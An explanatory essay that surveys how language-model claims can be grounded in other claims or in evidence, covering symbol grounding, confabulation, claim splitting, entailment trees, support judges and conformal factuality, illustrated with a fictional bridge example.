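# Grounding a language model's claims in other claims or in the world

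## Two senses in which a statement can be grounded

Language models produce fluent text whether or not it is true. A common remedy is to ask the model to support each statement with a source, a reason or a further statement. Developers call this grounding. Philosophers and cognitive scientists were already using the word for something else, the way in which words come to stand for things.

These uses concern different questions. One is how the word "bridge" comes to refer to bridges, and the other is what justifies believing that a particular bridge will carry a particular lorry. A person can answer either question fully without being able to answer the other. Anyone who has seen bridges and lorries understands the sentence "this bridge will hold a 20-tonne lorry", but understanding it gives no reason to think it true. A driver who can't read Welsh has good reason to believe a Welsh road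 sign, because highway authorities seldom put up false ones, but doesn't know what it means.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) divides grounding more finely, into five kinds. A word may connect to a thing in the world, to perceptions and movements, to other words, or to information in a knowledge base, and two speakers may ground a conversation by making sure they understand each other. Only the connection to a knowledge base comes near the question of belief. The paper's example of it is MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that searched a store of rules for diagnoses matching a patient's symptoms. A diagnosis can match the stored rules even if those rules are wrong.

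### How words come to refer to things

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything to the program itself, apart from what they mean to the people who read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese with only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of characters, finds more strings, and can keep looking them up without ever learning what any of them means.

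Harnad distinguished two versions of this predicament. The task is very hard for a learner who already speaks another language, though codebreakers have managed something like it with ancient scripts by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for a learner with no language at all, which was the position of a program that only rearranges symbols according to their shapes. As a way out, Harnad proposed starting with the senses. A learner first learns to tell one kind of thing from another, such as horses from mules, and attaches names to the kinds. Those names can then be used in descriptions of the form "An X is a Y that is Z", which introduce words for things the learner has never met.

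Harnad and several colleagues asked how many words would have to come from outside the dictionary in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), and took the question further in *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013). *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), by Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, gives the fullest figures, based on four English dictionaries.

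The team turned each dictionary into a graph, with a point for every word and an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. Some definitions form circles in this graph. If a dictionary explains "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", a reader who knows neither word cannot learn either. Most circles are longer, but the same rule holds, so a set of known words is enough to learn all the rest if and only if it contains at least one word from every circle. The unknown words then form no circle among themselves, so at least one of them is defined entirely by known words. The reader learns that word and repeats the process until no unknown words remain. The team calls a set that meets this condition a grounding set.

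To find the smallest set of words that can define all the others, the researchers first removed every word that appears in no definition, then repeated this step on the remaining words until there were none left to remove. The remaining words, called the Kernel, made up between 8 and 12 per cent of each dictionary. The Kernel can define everything else, but it still contains more words than necessary. Computer scientists know no fast general method for finding the smallest sufficient set within it. For the two larger dictionaries, several days of computing produced sets close to the smallest possible.

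| Dictionary | Words counted | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge International Dictionary of English | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman Dictionary of Contemporary English | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The smallest sets therefore make up between 1.3 and 1.5 per cent of the words counted. The publishers of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries had meant to define everything using a vocabulary of 2,000 words. The analysis found that they had not kept to it, and that fewer than 500 words would have been enough. Each dictionary contains a vast number of equally small sets, so no single set is privileged. People learn the Kernel words earlier than other words and use them more often. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that such words come from experience.

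Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues simplified heavily to get these counts. They used only the first meaning of each word, left out words such as "if" and "is", and ignored word order. A learner who also had to learn grammar and second meanings would presumably need more than 373 words to begin with. The researchers present the result as true in principle, and expect real speakers to keep mixing experience with description all their lives. Even without these simplifications, the number could not be zero, because "Grounding cannot be indirect all the way down", as Harnad (2024) writes in *Language Writ Large*.

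Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, find no agreed solution to the symbol grounding problem and propose measuring how far a system's symbols are grounded, instead of giving a yes or no. Researchers disagree about whether a language model's own words refer to anything. Harnad denies that they have any grounding, but he accepts that a model's text can teach a person new words, because the person already knows what enough of the other words refer to. A reader can therefore understand a model's answer about a bridge and still need a reason to believe it.

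### What entitles anyone to believe a claim

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Someone who doubts a claim can ask for other claims that support it, or can examine the thing it is about. For example, a haulage firm might ask a language model whether its lorries can use the Harlow bridge. The model answers, "No loaded lorry can safely cross the Harlow bridge", because "the inspection report gives a limit of 12 tonnes" and "every loaded lorry weighs more than 12 tonnes". These two claims support the answer, even though neither the bridge nor the report exists.

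The answer is a short grounding chain, which consists of a claim, the claims the model offers to support it, any claims that support those, and so on. Each step from a set of premises to the claim they supposedly support is a link, and this chain has only one. The chain stops at the claim about the report and the claim about the lorries, which are end claims because the model offers no support for either.

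The link has two gaps that are easy to miss. The report's 12-tonne limit may be wrong, for example because of a typing error or because builders have strengthened the bridge since the inspection. And a lorry over the limit may still cross safely, since engineers normally set a limit well below the load at which a bridge would fail. The link therefore depends on two hidden premises, which are claims it needs but does not state: that the report is right, and that nothing over the limit crosses safely.

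Once both hidden premises are written in, the conclusion follows. The report gives the limit as 12 tonnes and is right, so the limit is 12 tonnes. Every loaded lorry weighs more than that and is therefore over the limit. Nothing over the limit crosses safely, so no loaded lorry does. The four premises entail the conclusion, which means that anyone who accepts all of them has to accept it. Writing down the hidden premises makes the link valid, but it also adds two end claims to the chain, because neither premise has any support of its own.

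A person could do all of this at a desk. Checking each claim against the thing it is about takes different work. To check that the report gives a limit of 12 tonnes, someone has to find the figure in the report. That is enough because the claim is about a document, but it doesn't establish how much the bridge can bear. For that, an engineer would have to measure the structure or put a load on it. Someone could test the claim about lorries with a weighbridge, and a single loaded lorry weighing 9 tonnes would refute it.

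Harnad's argument carries over to claims only in part. Providing another claim, like looking up another word, leaves the reader with something further to ask about. But a few hundred well-checked claims could not support all the others the way a few hundred words support a dictionary. A definition can stipulate what a word means, so a reader who knows the defining words needs nothing else, whereas no definition fixes the weight of a lorry. Someone who has checked several hundred facts about other bridges still has to reason soundly from them to the Harlow bridge, or go and look at it.

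### Why a model can produce a claim that has no basis

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. During training, an automatic procedure compares each prediction with the token that came next in an existing text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. To generate an answer, the software repeatedly picks a token using these probabilities and adds it to the text. Unless developers connect the model to a search engine or a set of documents, no step in this procedure involves consulting the thing the sentence is about. Sentences about bridge inspections often go on to give a figure in tonnes, so such a figure will be probable in a sentence about a particular bridge even if the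 training text contained nothing about that bridge.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that errors of this kind are to be expected even when the training text contains none. They asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. Their proof compares producing statements with sorting them into valid and invalid. Under conditions that birthdays meet, such as having far more wrong candidates than right ones, the rate of error in producing statements is at least roughly twice the rate of error in sorting them:

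error rate in producing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting

A model can learn to sort correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a birthday is missing from the training text, the model can sort right dates from wrong ones no better than by tossing a coin. Its sorting error rate is then one half, and doubling that to get the rate at which it states wrong birthdays means near-certain error. A related result concerns facts that the training text mentions exactly once. If a fifth of all birthdays are mentioned only once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

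Later training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and none for admitting ignorance, so a model that guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains. Errors can also lead to more errors, because each new token depends on the tokens before it, including wrong ones. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes how one early mistake can set off a series of others.

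Most researchers call these errors hallucinations. A better word is confabulation, which means a plausible statement that a model produces without a basis and presents as if it had one. Such a statement can be true. If a model guessed people's birthdays at random, about one guess in 365 would be correct, but it would have no more basis than the wrong ones.

Abram Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, credits the term "confabulation" to a colleague and gives several reasons for preferring it to "hallucination". A hallucination affects sensory input, whereas the model's error is in its behaviour, which is output. People also think of hallucinations as mainly visual, but the model's error is verbal. Demski adds that people and models both tend to defend a confabulated story when the evidence goes against it. Harnad also favours the word but disagrees with this last point in the blog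 dialogue *On LLM "Hallucination" vs "Confabulation"* (2025), complaining that developers have trained models to admit error at once and apologise at length. This is the weakest of Demski's reasons, because how a model reacts to correction probably depends on its training, but the other reasons do not rely on it.

The word "confabulation" has its own drawbacks. *Confabulation* (2024) points out that both terms are psychiatric analogies that treat a program like a human patient, and that many authors use them interchangeably. Other authors use "confabulation" more narrowly. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), it covers only answers that stay wrong whatever anyone changes while the model is running, which excludes mistakes that a different prompt might fix.

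Demski also suggests that a confabulated sentence looks just like a well-founded one because a model has a single set of probabilities for what comes next, with no natural division between doubt about the facts and doubt about how to continue the text. This may overstate the case, since Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answer is accurate. But those signals don't automatically show up in the wording, which is all the haulage firm sees. "The inspection report gives a limit of 12 tonnes" reads the same whether the figure comes from a report or from the way such sentences usually go. Links between claims can have the same fault. When Demski asked the models of early 2025 for new mathematical proofs, the results looked plausible at first, but on closer reading one of the steps assumed what the proof was supposed to establish.

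## How a system supports a claim with further claims

A faulty step in an argument can read as well as a sound one, so a reader needs to be able to examine each step separately. Several writers have proposed that a language model should set out the support for its claims in pieces small enough for a person or another program to check. Their reasons differ, and this affects what the model has to produce.

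### Why people want the support set out

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) imagine a system that gives detailed reasoning for its claims, including proofs, evidence and sources. They expect AI systems to one day make claims that people could not have worked out themselves, but people can sometimes follow an argument they could not have invented. They distinguish two kinds of explanation. A rationalising explanation gives grounds for believing a claim, such as an argument or a proof. A process explanation describes how the system arrived at the claim, for instance by finding it on Wikipedia. A rationalising explanation may help a reader even if it played no part in producing the claim.

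Evans and colleagues add that it is hard to find true grounds for a false claim, so a system that has to give grounds should be less likely to state falsehoods. But the conclusion of the bridge answer could be false even if both of its stated grounds are true, because one of the hidden premises could be false.

In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski argues that a model should not only give grounds for its claims but also prefer reasons to rationalisations. This means following an argument where it leads instead of planning ahead to justify a particular answer. If the model cannot reach that answer by valid steps, it should give up the answer rather than use invalid steps. Demski expects AI companies to use models for research on making stronger models safe, where a convincing but wrong solution could go unnoticed until people had built on it.

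The forum post *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”* focuses more on everyday questions. Its writer expects models to keep making things up occasionally, and worries that generated text will make original human testimony hard to find. Chatbots already attach links to their claims, but readers seldom open them. The writer proposes that the model answer with an exact quotation from a primary source and name the person who wrote it. A small, fast model would check the transcription, and the reader could expand the quotation into the full document. Each factual claim would then have a person responsible for it, and a label would mark the model's own inferences.

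A commenter objected that this works only when somebody has stated the fact explicitly. The haulage firm could learn the weight limit from a quotation, but probably nobody has written down whether its lorries can cross. For such questions, the writer suggests having one copy of the model write an explanation from its sources and then check that every claim in it has a source.

Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, want finer labels. They gave four commercial systems a report on a fictional company and asked for its revenue. One system repeated the figure, one quoted it with some context and one rounded it. The fourth gave the report's figure for total revenue as "revenue", assuming that this was what the question meant. A checker with only the labels "supported" and "unsupported" would pass all four. Sarkar and colleagues fear that readers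 who see "supported" will not ask how, so they propose naming the kind of support. Their provisional list would apply to the bridge like this:

| Kind of support | What the report states | What the model claims |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The weight limit is 12 tonnes. | "The weight limit is 12 tonnes." |
| Paraphrase | The weight limit is 12 tonnes. | No vehicle over 12 tonnes may use the bridge. |
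| Deduction | The weight limit is 12 tonnes. | A 20-tonne lorry is over the limit. |
| Induction | The last five inspections all gave 12 tonnes. | The next inspection will probably give 12 tonnes. |
| Support that needs an assumption | The weight limit is 12 tonnes. | A 20-tonne lorry cannot cross safely. |

Sarkar and colleagues propose this list but have not yet tested it on readers or annotators. They see a difficulty with the last kind, because almost any inference needs some unstated premise. Even the paraphrase in the table holds only if the limit applies to each vehicle rather than to everything on the bridge at once.

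### Splitting an answer into claims

To check an answer piece by piece, an evaluator must first divide it into claims. A forecast that it will rain in New York and stay dry in San Francisco makes two claims, and one may be true without the other. Evans and colleagues recommend evaluating each claim separately but in the context of the earlier ones, because context affects what a claim means and can expose contradictions.

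*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a system that uses a language model to split answers into claims in three stages. The model first removes content that cannot be checked, such as opinions. It then looks for ambiguity. For example, a sentence that credits AI with progress in clean energy and farming at two companies could mean that both companies benefited in both ways, or that each benefited in one. If the surrounding text does not resolve the ambiguity, Claimify excludes the sentence. This happened to at most 5.4 per cent of sentences with any model in the study. Finally, the model writes out the separate claims and puts any inferred context in square brackets.

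Each claim should make sense alone, but it is hard to say how much context that takes. Suppose a podcast about electric cars mentions John Smith's support for government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a fact-checker might find Smith opposing regulation of health care and mark it false. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether adding context changes the result of a fact-check. They write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both versions, and compare the results. For every method they tried, roughly a fifth of the claims lacked context that changed the verdict or the evidence behind it.

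"The limit is 12 tonnes" would need the name of the bridge and the date of the inspection, since builders may have strengthened the bridge afterwards. Claimify is weak at handling dates. It can flag "next year" as ambiguous, but it may flag nothing if a sentence doesn't mention time.

There is also no obvious place to stop splitting. The sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but it also implies that California has banned something and that California exists. Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three earlier methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. They used GPT-4o both to split the answers and to judge the results.

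| Method | Claims judged | Claims that follow from the original text | Checkable information that the claims cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

The methods that produced more claims also made more mistakes. About 3,000 of DnD's claims did not follow from the source text, so a fact-checker would have been testing claims that were not in the answer. The number of claims may not be the only cause, because DnD and SAFE also had no instructions for sentences with nothing to check. VeriScore made few such mistakes but missed almost half of the checkable information, so an answer could pass every check on VeriScore's claims and still contain errors in the information VeriScore missed.

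### Building a chain backwards from an answer

Splitting an answer shows what it claims but gives no reason to believe it. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) describes a full procedure for finding reasons. Its model is small and old by current standards, but the algorithm shows clearly how a program can build a grounding chain. For a multiple-choice question, Entailer turns each option into a statement, tries to support each one, and picks the option with the best support.

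The researchers trained a single language model to do three jobs:

1. Given a claim, propose premises that might entail it.
2. Given a claim, score from 0 to 1 whether it is true.
3. Given a claim and some premises, score from 0 to 1 whether the premises entail the claim, whether or not they are true.

The second job checks the first, since a model may generate premises that it would reject if asked about them directly. An early version without this check produced the argument that a rabbit has six legs because it is an animal and animals have six legs. The researchers paid people to label the faults in 3,673 such bad arguments and used the labels to train the system for the second and third jobs. When they write that the model "believes" a premise, they mean only that it answers yes when asked whether the premise is true.

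Entailer starts by scoring the claim directly, which amounts to a guess. It then proposes premises and calculates how well they support the claim:

score of the argument = score of premise 1 × score of premise 2 × … × score of the link

If the argument scores higher than the guess, Entailer keeps the premises and treats each one as a new claim to support. If not, it discards them, and the claim becomes an end claim. When a claim's score improves, the scores of the claims above it rise too. In the fullest version, Entailer tried six sets of premises for each answer and built chains up to three levels deep.

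With invented scores, a tree for the bridge might look like this:

- No loaded lorry can safely cross the Harlow bridge (guess 0.60, argument 0.76)
  - The inspection report gives a limit of 12 tonnes (guess 0.95)
  - Every loaded lorry weighs more than 12 tonnes (guess 0.70, argument 0.84)
    - Every empty lorry weighs at least 9 tonnes (guess 0.90)
    - Every load weighs at least 4 tonnes (guess 0.95)

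Suppose the model scores the upper link at 0.95 and the lower one at 0.98. Multiplying the scores of the first two premises and the upper link gives 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.63, which is above the guess of 0.60, so Entailer keeps these premises. It then looks for support for the claim about loaded lorries. The claims about empty lorries and loads, with the lower link, give 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.84, up from 0.70, which raises the top claim's score to 0.76. No argument for the claim about the report scores above 0.95, so that claim stays an end claim.

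The chain therefore stops at claims the model is confident in, even if nobody has checked them. A model could score the claim about the report at 0.95 just because sentences about inspection reports often contain such figures. The method works best when a model is unsure of a conclusion but has good reason to be confident in the premises. For example, Entailer was unsure whether a suit of armour conducts electricity, but confident that armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity.

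On two sets of test questions, Entailer chose the right answer about 75 per cent of the time, much the same as when it answered without building an argument. Six people from the researchers' own institute compared 100 pairs of explanations from Entailer and an earlier system, Macaw. They found that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70 per cent of Entailer's explanations and 34 per cent of Macaw's. They also judged about 90 per cent of Entailer's premises correct. All these explanations were for correct answers, so the ratings do not show how convincing Entailer could be when it was wrong.

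Tafjord and colleagues also studied 51 questions on which the model's guess was right but its best argument led to a wrong answer. A third of these errors came from a false premise, such as that plants grow closer together when water is scarce. Another fifth came from faulty questions. The remaining 47 per cent were errors of reasoning, most often a premise that nearly repeated the claim it was meant to support. Some arguments treated a sufficient cause as a necessary one, such as the argument that cooking requires a fire because cooking requires heat and fire can provide it. Others applied a general rule to an exception. For example, seeds are often inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit, but its seeds are on the outside.

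Entailer starts with an answer and then looks for ways to justify it, which Demski warns against. But it does this for every option, so a poorly supported answer can lose to a better supported one. A system that looked for support only for its first answer would lack this safeguard.

### Ending the tree in evidence

Sanders and Van Durme (2026) built *Bonsai*, a system that uses GPT-4o to divide a claim into smaller and smaller parts until the grammar allows no further division. "The hurricane affected Barbuda, Cuba, and Haiti" becomes three claims, one for each place. Entailer's premises can introduce new facts, but Bonsai's claims are only parts of the original. If all three are true, so is the original. Bonsai then checks whether documents, images or video support each part, instead of relying on the model's beliefs.

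Bonsai searches the source material for the observations most relevant to each smallest part, usually three to ten. The model first estimates how likely the claim is based on a general description of the source, then revises the estimate after each observation and explains the change. The system can then prune the tree by removing parts with low scores. If the source described damage only in Barbuda and Cuba, Bonsai could drop the part about Haiti and keep the rest.

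One published example shows why these scores need careful reading. The claim was that the first photons would be captured on the main camera of the Webb space telescope, and the source was a video. The estimate was 30 per cent after an observation that a rocket was visible, rose to 70 per cent because the telescope appeared in the video, and reached 80 per cent because its name was on the rocket. Bonsai was choosing between statements about different events, and these observations suggest that this statement belonged to the video. But they give hardly any reason to believe what it says about the camera, because none of them concerns photons or a camera.

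Combining the scores is also difficult. According to probability theory, the system should multiply them, with each score taking the other parts into account. But Sanders and Van Durme found that this penalises answers with more parts. If every part scores 0.9, a claim with two parts gets 0.81 and a claim with six gets 0.53. A more detailed claim is less likely to be entirely true, but the number of parts also depends on how finely the system happened to split it.

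When answers differ in their number of parts, the researchers average the scores instead. This can hide a serious fault, since five parts at 0.95 and one at 0.05 average 0.80 even though the whole claim is almost certainly false. Their third method shows all the parts and scores to GPT-4o and lets it choose, which makes the final decision harder to inspect.

Bonsai answered school science questions by searching a store of facts. It got 87.7 per cent right by multiplying scores and 95.6 per cent right when GPT-4o made the final choice. GPT-4o alone, without the store of facts, scored 96.0 per cent on a closely related set of questions. The tree therefore did little to improve accuracy there, and its benefit was a record that a reader could inspect and correct. The gains were clearer with news videos, where accuracy rose from 76 to 89 per cent after the system searched the footage again using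 the smallest claims.

### Judging support without formal logic

Each of these systems needs a way to decide whether one piece of text supports another. Unless it translates the text into formal logic, it must rely on human judgement or on models that imitate it.

In 2023, Rashkin and colleagues proposed a widely used standard for people judging whether a document supports a claim. A claim passes if a reader could say that it holds according to the document, whether or not the document is right. For example, "The limit is 12 tonnes" passes if the source report gives that figure, even if the figure is a misprint.

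To automate this judgement, developers mostly either train an entailment classifier, usually a fairly small model, on pairs of texts that people have labelled, or describe the task to a general language model and ask for a verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson compared the two methods on 80 claims that they had labelled themselves. GPT-4o's verdicts differed from their labels on 5 claims, while a classifier's differed on 32 in one configuration and 12 in another. The test was fairly easy because it covered only whether a claim followed from a sentence and its immediate context.

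*HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) used longer texts, including news articles and meeting transcripts. The system divides a summary into claims and sorts them by whether the source states them directly or a reader has to infer them. Two small classifiers check the first kind. For the second, GPT-4o writes a numbered argument from the source and checks each step. The table compares the system's verdicts with human labels, using balanced accuracy. This measure gives equal weight to recognising supported and unsupported text, so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

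| Method | Average over five datasets | Claims from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| MiniCheck-FT5, a small classifier | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| HalluTree | 74.6% | 83.7% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger classifier | 76.1% | 83.0% |

The best of these methods was wrong about a quarter of the time. The judge was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so current models may well do better.

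The results also don't show that splitting consistently helps. HalluTree scored two points higher on average than GPT-4o judging in one pass, but almost all of the gain came from the Wikipedia claims, many of which require inference. The two were nearly level on the other four datasets, and the tree did slightly worse on meeting transcripts. The larger classifier had the best average without building a tree. Metropolitansky and Larson likewise cite three earlier studies in which finer splitting did not consistently improve fact-checking.

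One reason may be that mistakes accumulate across claims. HalluTree accepts a summary only if every checkable claim in it passes. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 40 per cent of summaries made up of ten good claims. Splitting seems most useful when a single judgement would have to combine several facts, and least useful when the source states the claim directly.

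### When the premises are not enough

Judging whether several premises support a conclusion is harder than matching a claim to a passage, partly because people disagree about how much support is enough. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, argue that the lack of a clear standard had held back systems of this kind. Earlier projects had asked annotators only whether the reasoning went wrong, so some expected strict deduction while others accepted common sense. Two annotators gave the same verdict on 70 per cent of the arguments in Entailer's data, and on 61 per cent in a larger collection. Most of the arguments in both had passed as valid, but Weir and colleagues found many with irrelevant premises or fallacies.

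They replaced the single question with several from informal logic, the study of everyday argument. Annotators rate each premise from 1 to 5 on whether it is true, whether it is relevant and whether it repeats another premise. They then rate whether the premises together are sufficient to make the conclusion reasonable. More than 30 rules connect these ratings. For instance, if any premise gets 3 or less on any question, the argument cannot get more than 4 for sufficiency. An argument with a final rating of 4 or 5 counts as valid, which allows for an unnecessary premise or a small gap that would not bother an ordinary reader.

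Four of the researchers used this protocol to rate about 1,000 arguments written by GPT-4 and ChatGPT. They called the dataset RDTE, short for Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment. Before discussing their differences, they agreed on 79 per cent of the arguments. Their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.53, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for Entailer's data. This is a substantial improvement, although people who had not written the rules might agree less often.

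Only 27 per cent of the arguments passed. One that failed was for the claim that the actor Frank Vincent had appeared in several mob films directed by Ralph De Vito. Its premises were that Vincent had appeared in several mob films and that De Vito had directed several, but they did not establish that these were the same films.

Models are more lenient. On the science questions, GPT-4 with the full instructions accepted 90 per cent of the arguments that the researchers considered valid, but 45 per cent of the arguments it accepted were invalid. The instructions helped only in some cases. On a combined score that penalises wrong acceptances most, they raised GPT-4 from 44 to 58 on science questions but only from 48 to 49 on questions about Wikipedia articles, and they slightly lowered ChatGPT's score on science. Sarkar and colleagues also cite research in which detailed instructions barely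 improved agreement between models and people.

Training worked better than instructions. Weir and colleagues trained smaller models on thousands of GPT-4's judgements and used them to check links in TreeWise, a tree-building system. Its accuracy rose from 72.8 to 79.2 per cent on science questions and from 46.1 to 51.3 per cent on the Wikipedia questions. The quality of its trees also improved, but that is weaker evidence because GPT-4 scored the trees and the new checkers were trained on its judgements.

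The bridge tree has the same kind of gap as the argument about De Vito's films. Its upper link scored 0.95, even though no premise covers whether the report is right or whether an overweight lorry might cross safely. A lenient judge would accept the link, as many people would, and Tafjord and colleagues define entailment to include whatever a person would typically infer. A stricter judge might score the link at 0.30. The argument's score would then fall from 0.76 to 0.24, well below the guess of 0.60, and Entailer would discard it.

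Adding the two hidden premises repairs the link but can lower the total score. Suppose the model gives 0.90 to "the report is right" and 0.90 to "nothing over the limit crosses safely", and the judge now scores the link at 0.99. The complete argument gets 0.64, which is well above the incomplete argument's score with the strict judge but below its 0.76 with the lenient one. With the lenient judge, the system will therefore prefer the version that leaves its assumptions unstated.

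A model with information about safety margins should also give the second hidden premise a low score. If that score is only 0.40, the complete argument's score drops to 0.28. A system with a strict judge would then discard both arguments and present the answer as an end claim, with no support.

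## How speculative claims are marked

If a system finds no acceptable argument for the bridge answer, it can still show the answer to the haulage firm with a warning, such as the word "possibly", a percentage or a coloured background. How the firm should respond depends on what the warning means.

### Three things a mark can mean

A developer may mark a claim because the system found no support for it. If a search fails to turn up the Harlow inspection report, the claim "the report gives a limit of 12 tonnes" has no support, but it may still be true, and someone can keep looking. A mark can also mean that a claim is probably false, such as "nothing over the limit crosses safely", since engineers set limits with a safety margin. Or it can mean that the writer is assuming the claim to see what follows, as in "suppose the inspection report is right".

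An assumption does not have to be probable. The usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational begins by supposing that it equals a fraction p/q. Then p² = 2q², so p² is even. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) uses this proof to show that a step can depend on an earlier one. The assumption is false, and the proof works by deriving a contradiction from it. A system that deleted every improbable claim would delete the assumption, and the rest of the proof would make no sense.

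An assumed premise also affects the conclusion differently from an improbable one. Anyone who assumes that the inspection report is right can conclude only that if it is right, the lorries cannot cross. That conditional may be certain, whereas an improbable premise leaves the conclusion in doubt. A reader who sees only the word "speculative" can't tell whether to look for a document, expect the claim to be false or put an "if" in front of the conclusion.

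### Where the marks come from

The simplest way to mark speculative claims is to ask the model how confident it is in each one. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) had GPT-4 score each claim in an answer from 0 to 1. Their prompt reserved 1 for facts as obvious as "1+1=2" and 0 for things hardly anyone could know, such as the birthdays of obscure people. Such a score partly measures how well known a subject is, so a claim about the limit on a minor bridge might score low even if the model had just read the limit in the inspection report.

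In another method, based on sampling, GPT-4 answered the same question five more times, then classified each new answer as supporting, contradicting or not addressing the original claim. Claims that recurred most often scored highest. But a model can repeat the same confabulation, so agreement among samples does not prove that a claim is true.

A system can also compute a claim's score from the links beneath it. Entailer, for example, multiplies the scores of the premises by the score of the link from the premises to the claim. Of these methods, only this one explicitly carries doubt up from lower in the chain, though its inputs are still the model's own scores.

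### How doubt accumulates along a chain

Suppose an argument runs in ten links from a laboratory test of the Harlow bridge's steel to the conclusion that a lorry can cross. Each link is 95 per cent likely to hold. If the errors are independent, so that a failure in one link makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely, the probability that all ten hold is:

0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

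Errors in a model's reasoning are unlikely to be independent, since one wrong figure can make several links fail. In the worst case, each of the ten links fails in a different 5 per cent of cases, and the argument holds in the remaining 50 per cent. If the links always fail together, it holds in 95 per cent. The true figure must lie between these two.

| Number of links, each 95% likely to hold | All hold, if errors are independent | All hold, in the worst case |
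|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% |

Each of the ten links would have to be 99 per cent likely to hold to guarantee a 90 per cent chance that they all hold, however they depend on one another.

These percentages cover only the links. The end claims must also be true for the argument to succeed, although its conclusion can be true even if the argument fails. A mark of "95 per cent" beside the last step may be right about that step, but a reader will probably take it as the chance that the whole argument is sound, which could be as low as 50 per cent.

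### Deleting claims until the rest is reliable

Instead of marking doubtful claims, a system can delete them. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, does this with a statistical guarantee. It takes its name from conformal prediction, a technique that uses checked examples to decide how cautious a system must be. It works as follows:

1. A model answers a set of sample questions. Software splits the answers into claims and gives each claim a score, by any of the methods above.
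2. People check every claim against a reference, such as Wikipedia.
3. For each answer, the software finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim. If the highest-scoring false claim has 0.55, the threshold must be just above 0.55.
4. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate, α. The software sorts the thresholds from the *n* sample answers and picks the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 answers and α = 0.1, this is the 90th lowest.
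5. When the model answers a new question, the software deletes every claim that scores below the chosen threshold, and the model rewrites the rest as prose.

The guarantee is:

probability that every remaining claim is correct ≥ 1 − α

The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, which is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 sample questions, this threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places when sorted among the thresholds for those 99. In 90 of those places, the chosen threshold is high enough to remove every false claim from the new answer.

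The proof does not require the scores to be good. Random scores would give the same guarantee, but the system would have to delete far more true claims to achieve it. "Correct" here means only that the reference supports the claim.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections, scoring claims by repeated sampling. About a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of errors, and deleting around half of the claims raised this to about 80 per cent. On questions people typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, deleting only a tenth of the claims produced the same gain.

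### Keeping a claim only with its premises

Deleting claims one at a time can break an argument. Suppose the bridge answer contains these claims:

- The inspection report gives a limit of 12 tonnes (0.9).
- The inspection report is right (0.5).
- The limit is 12 tonnes (0.7).

A threshold of 0.6 deletes the second claim but keeps the third, which depends on the second. This could easily happen with repeated sampling, because many answers would state the limit without mentioning whether the report is reliable.

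*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore redefines a correct answer as one in which each remaining claim follows from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims kept before it. GPT-4o first draws a graph showing which claims depend on which. At each possible threshold, the software removes the claims that score below it, then any claim that has lost a premise. People check what remains, and the software chooses the threshold as before. In the bridge example, the software would also remove "the limit is 12 tonnes".

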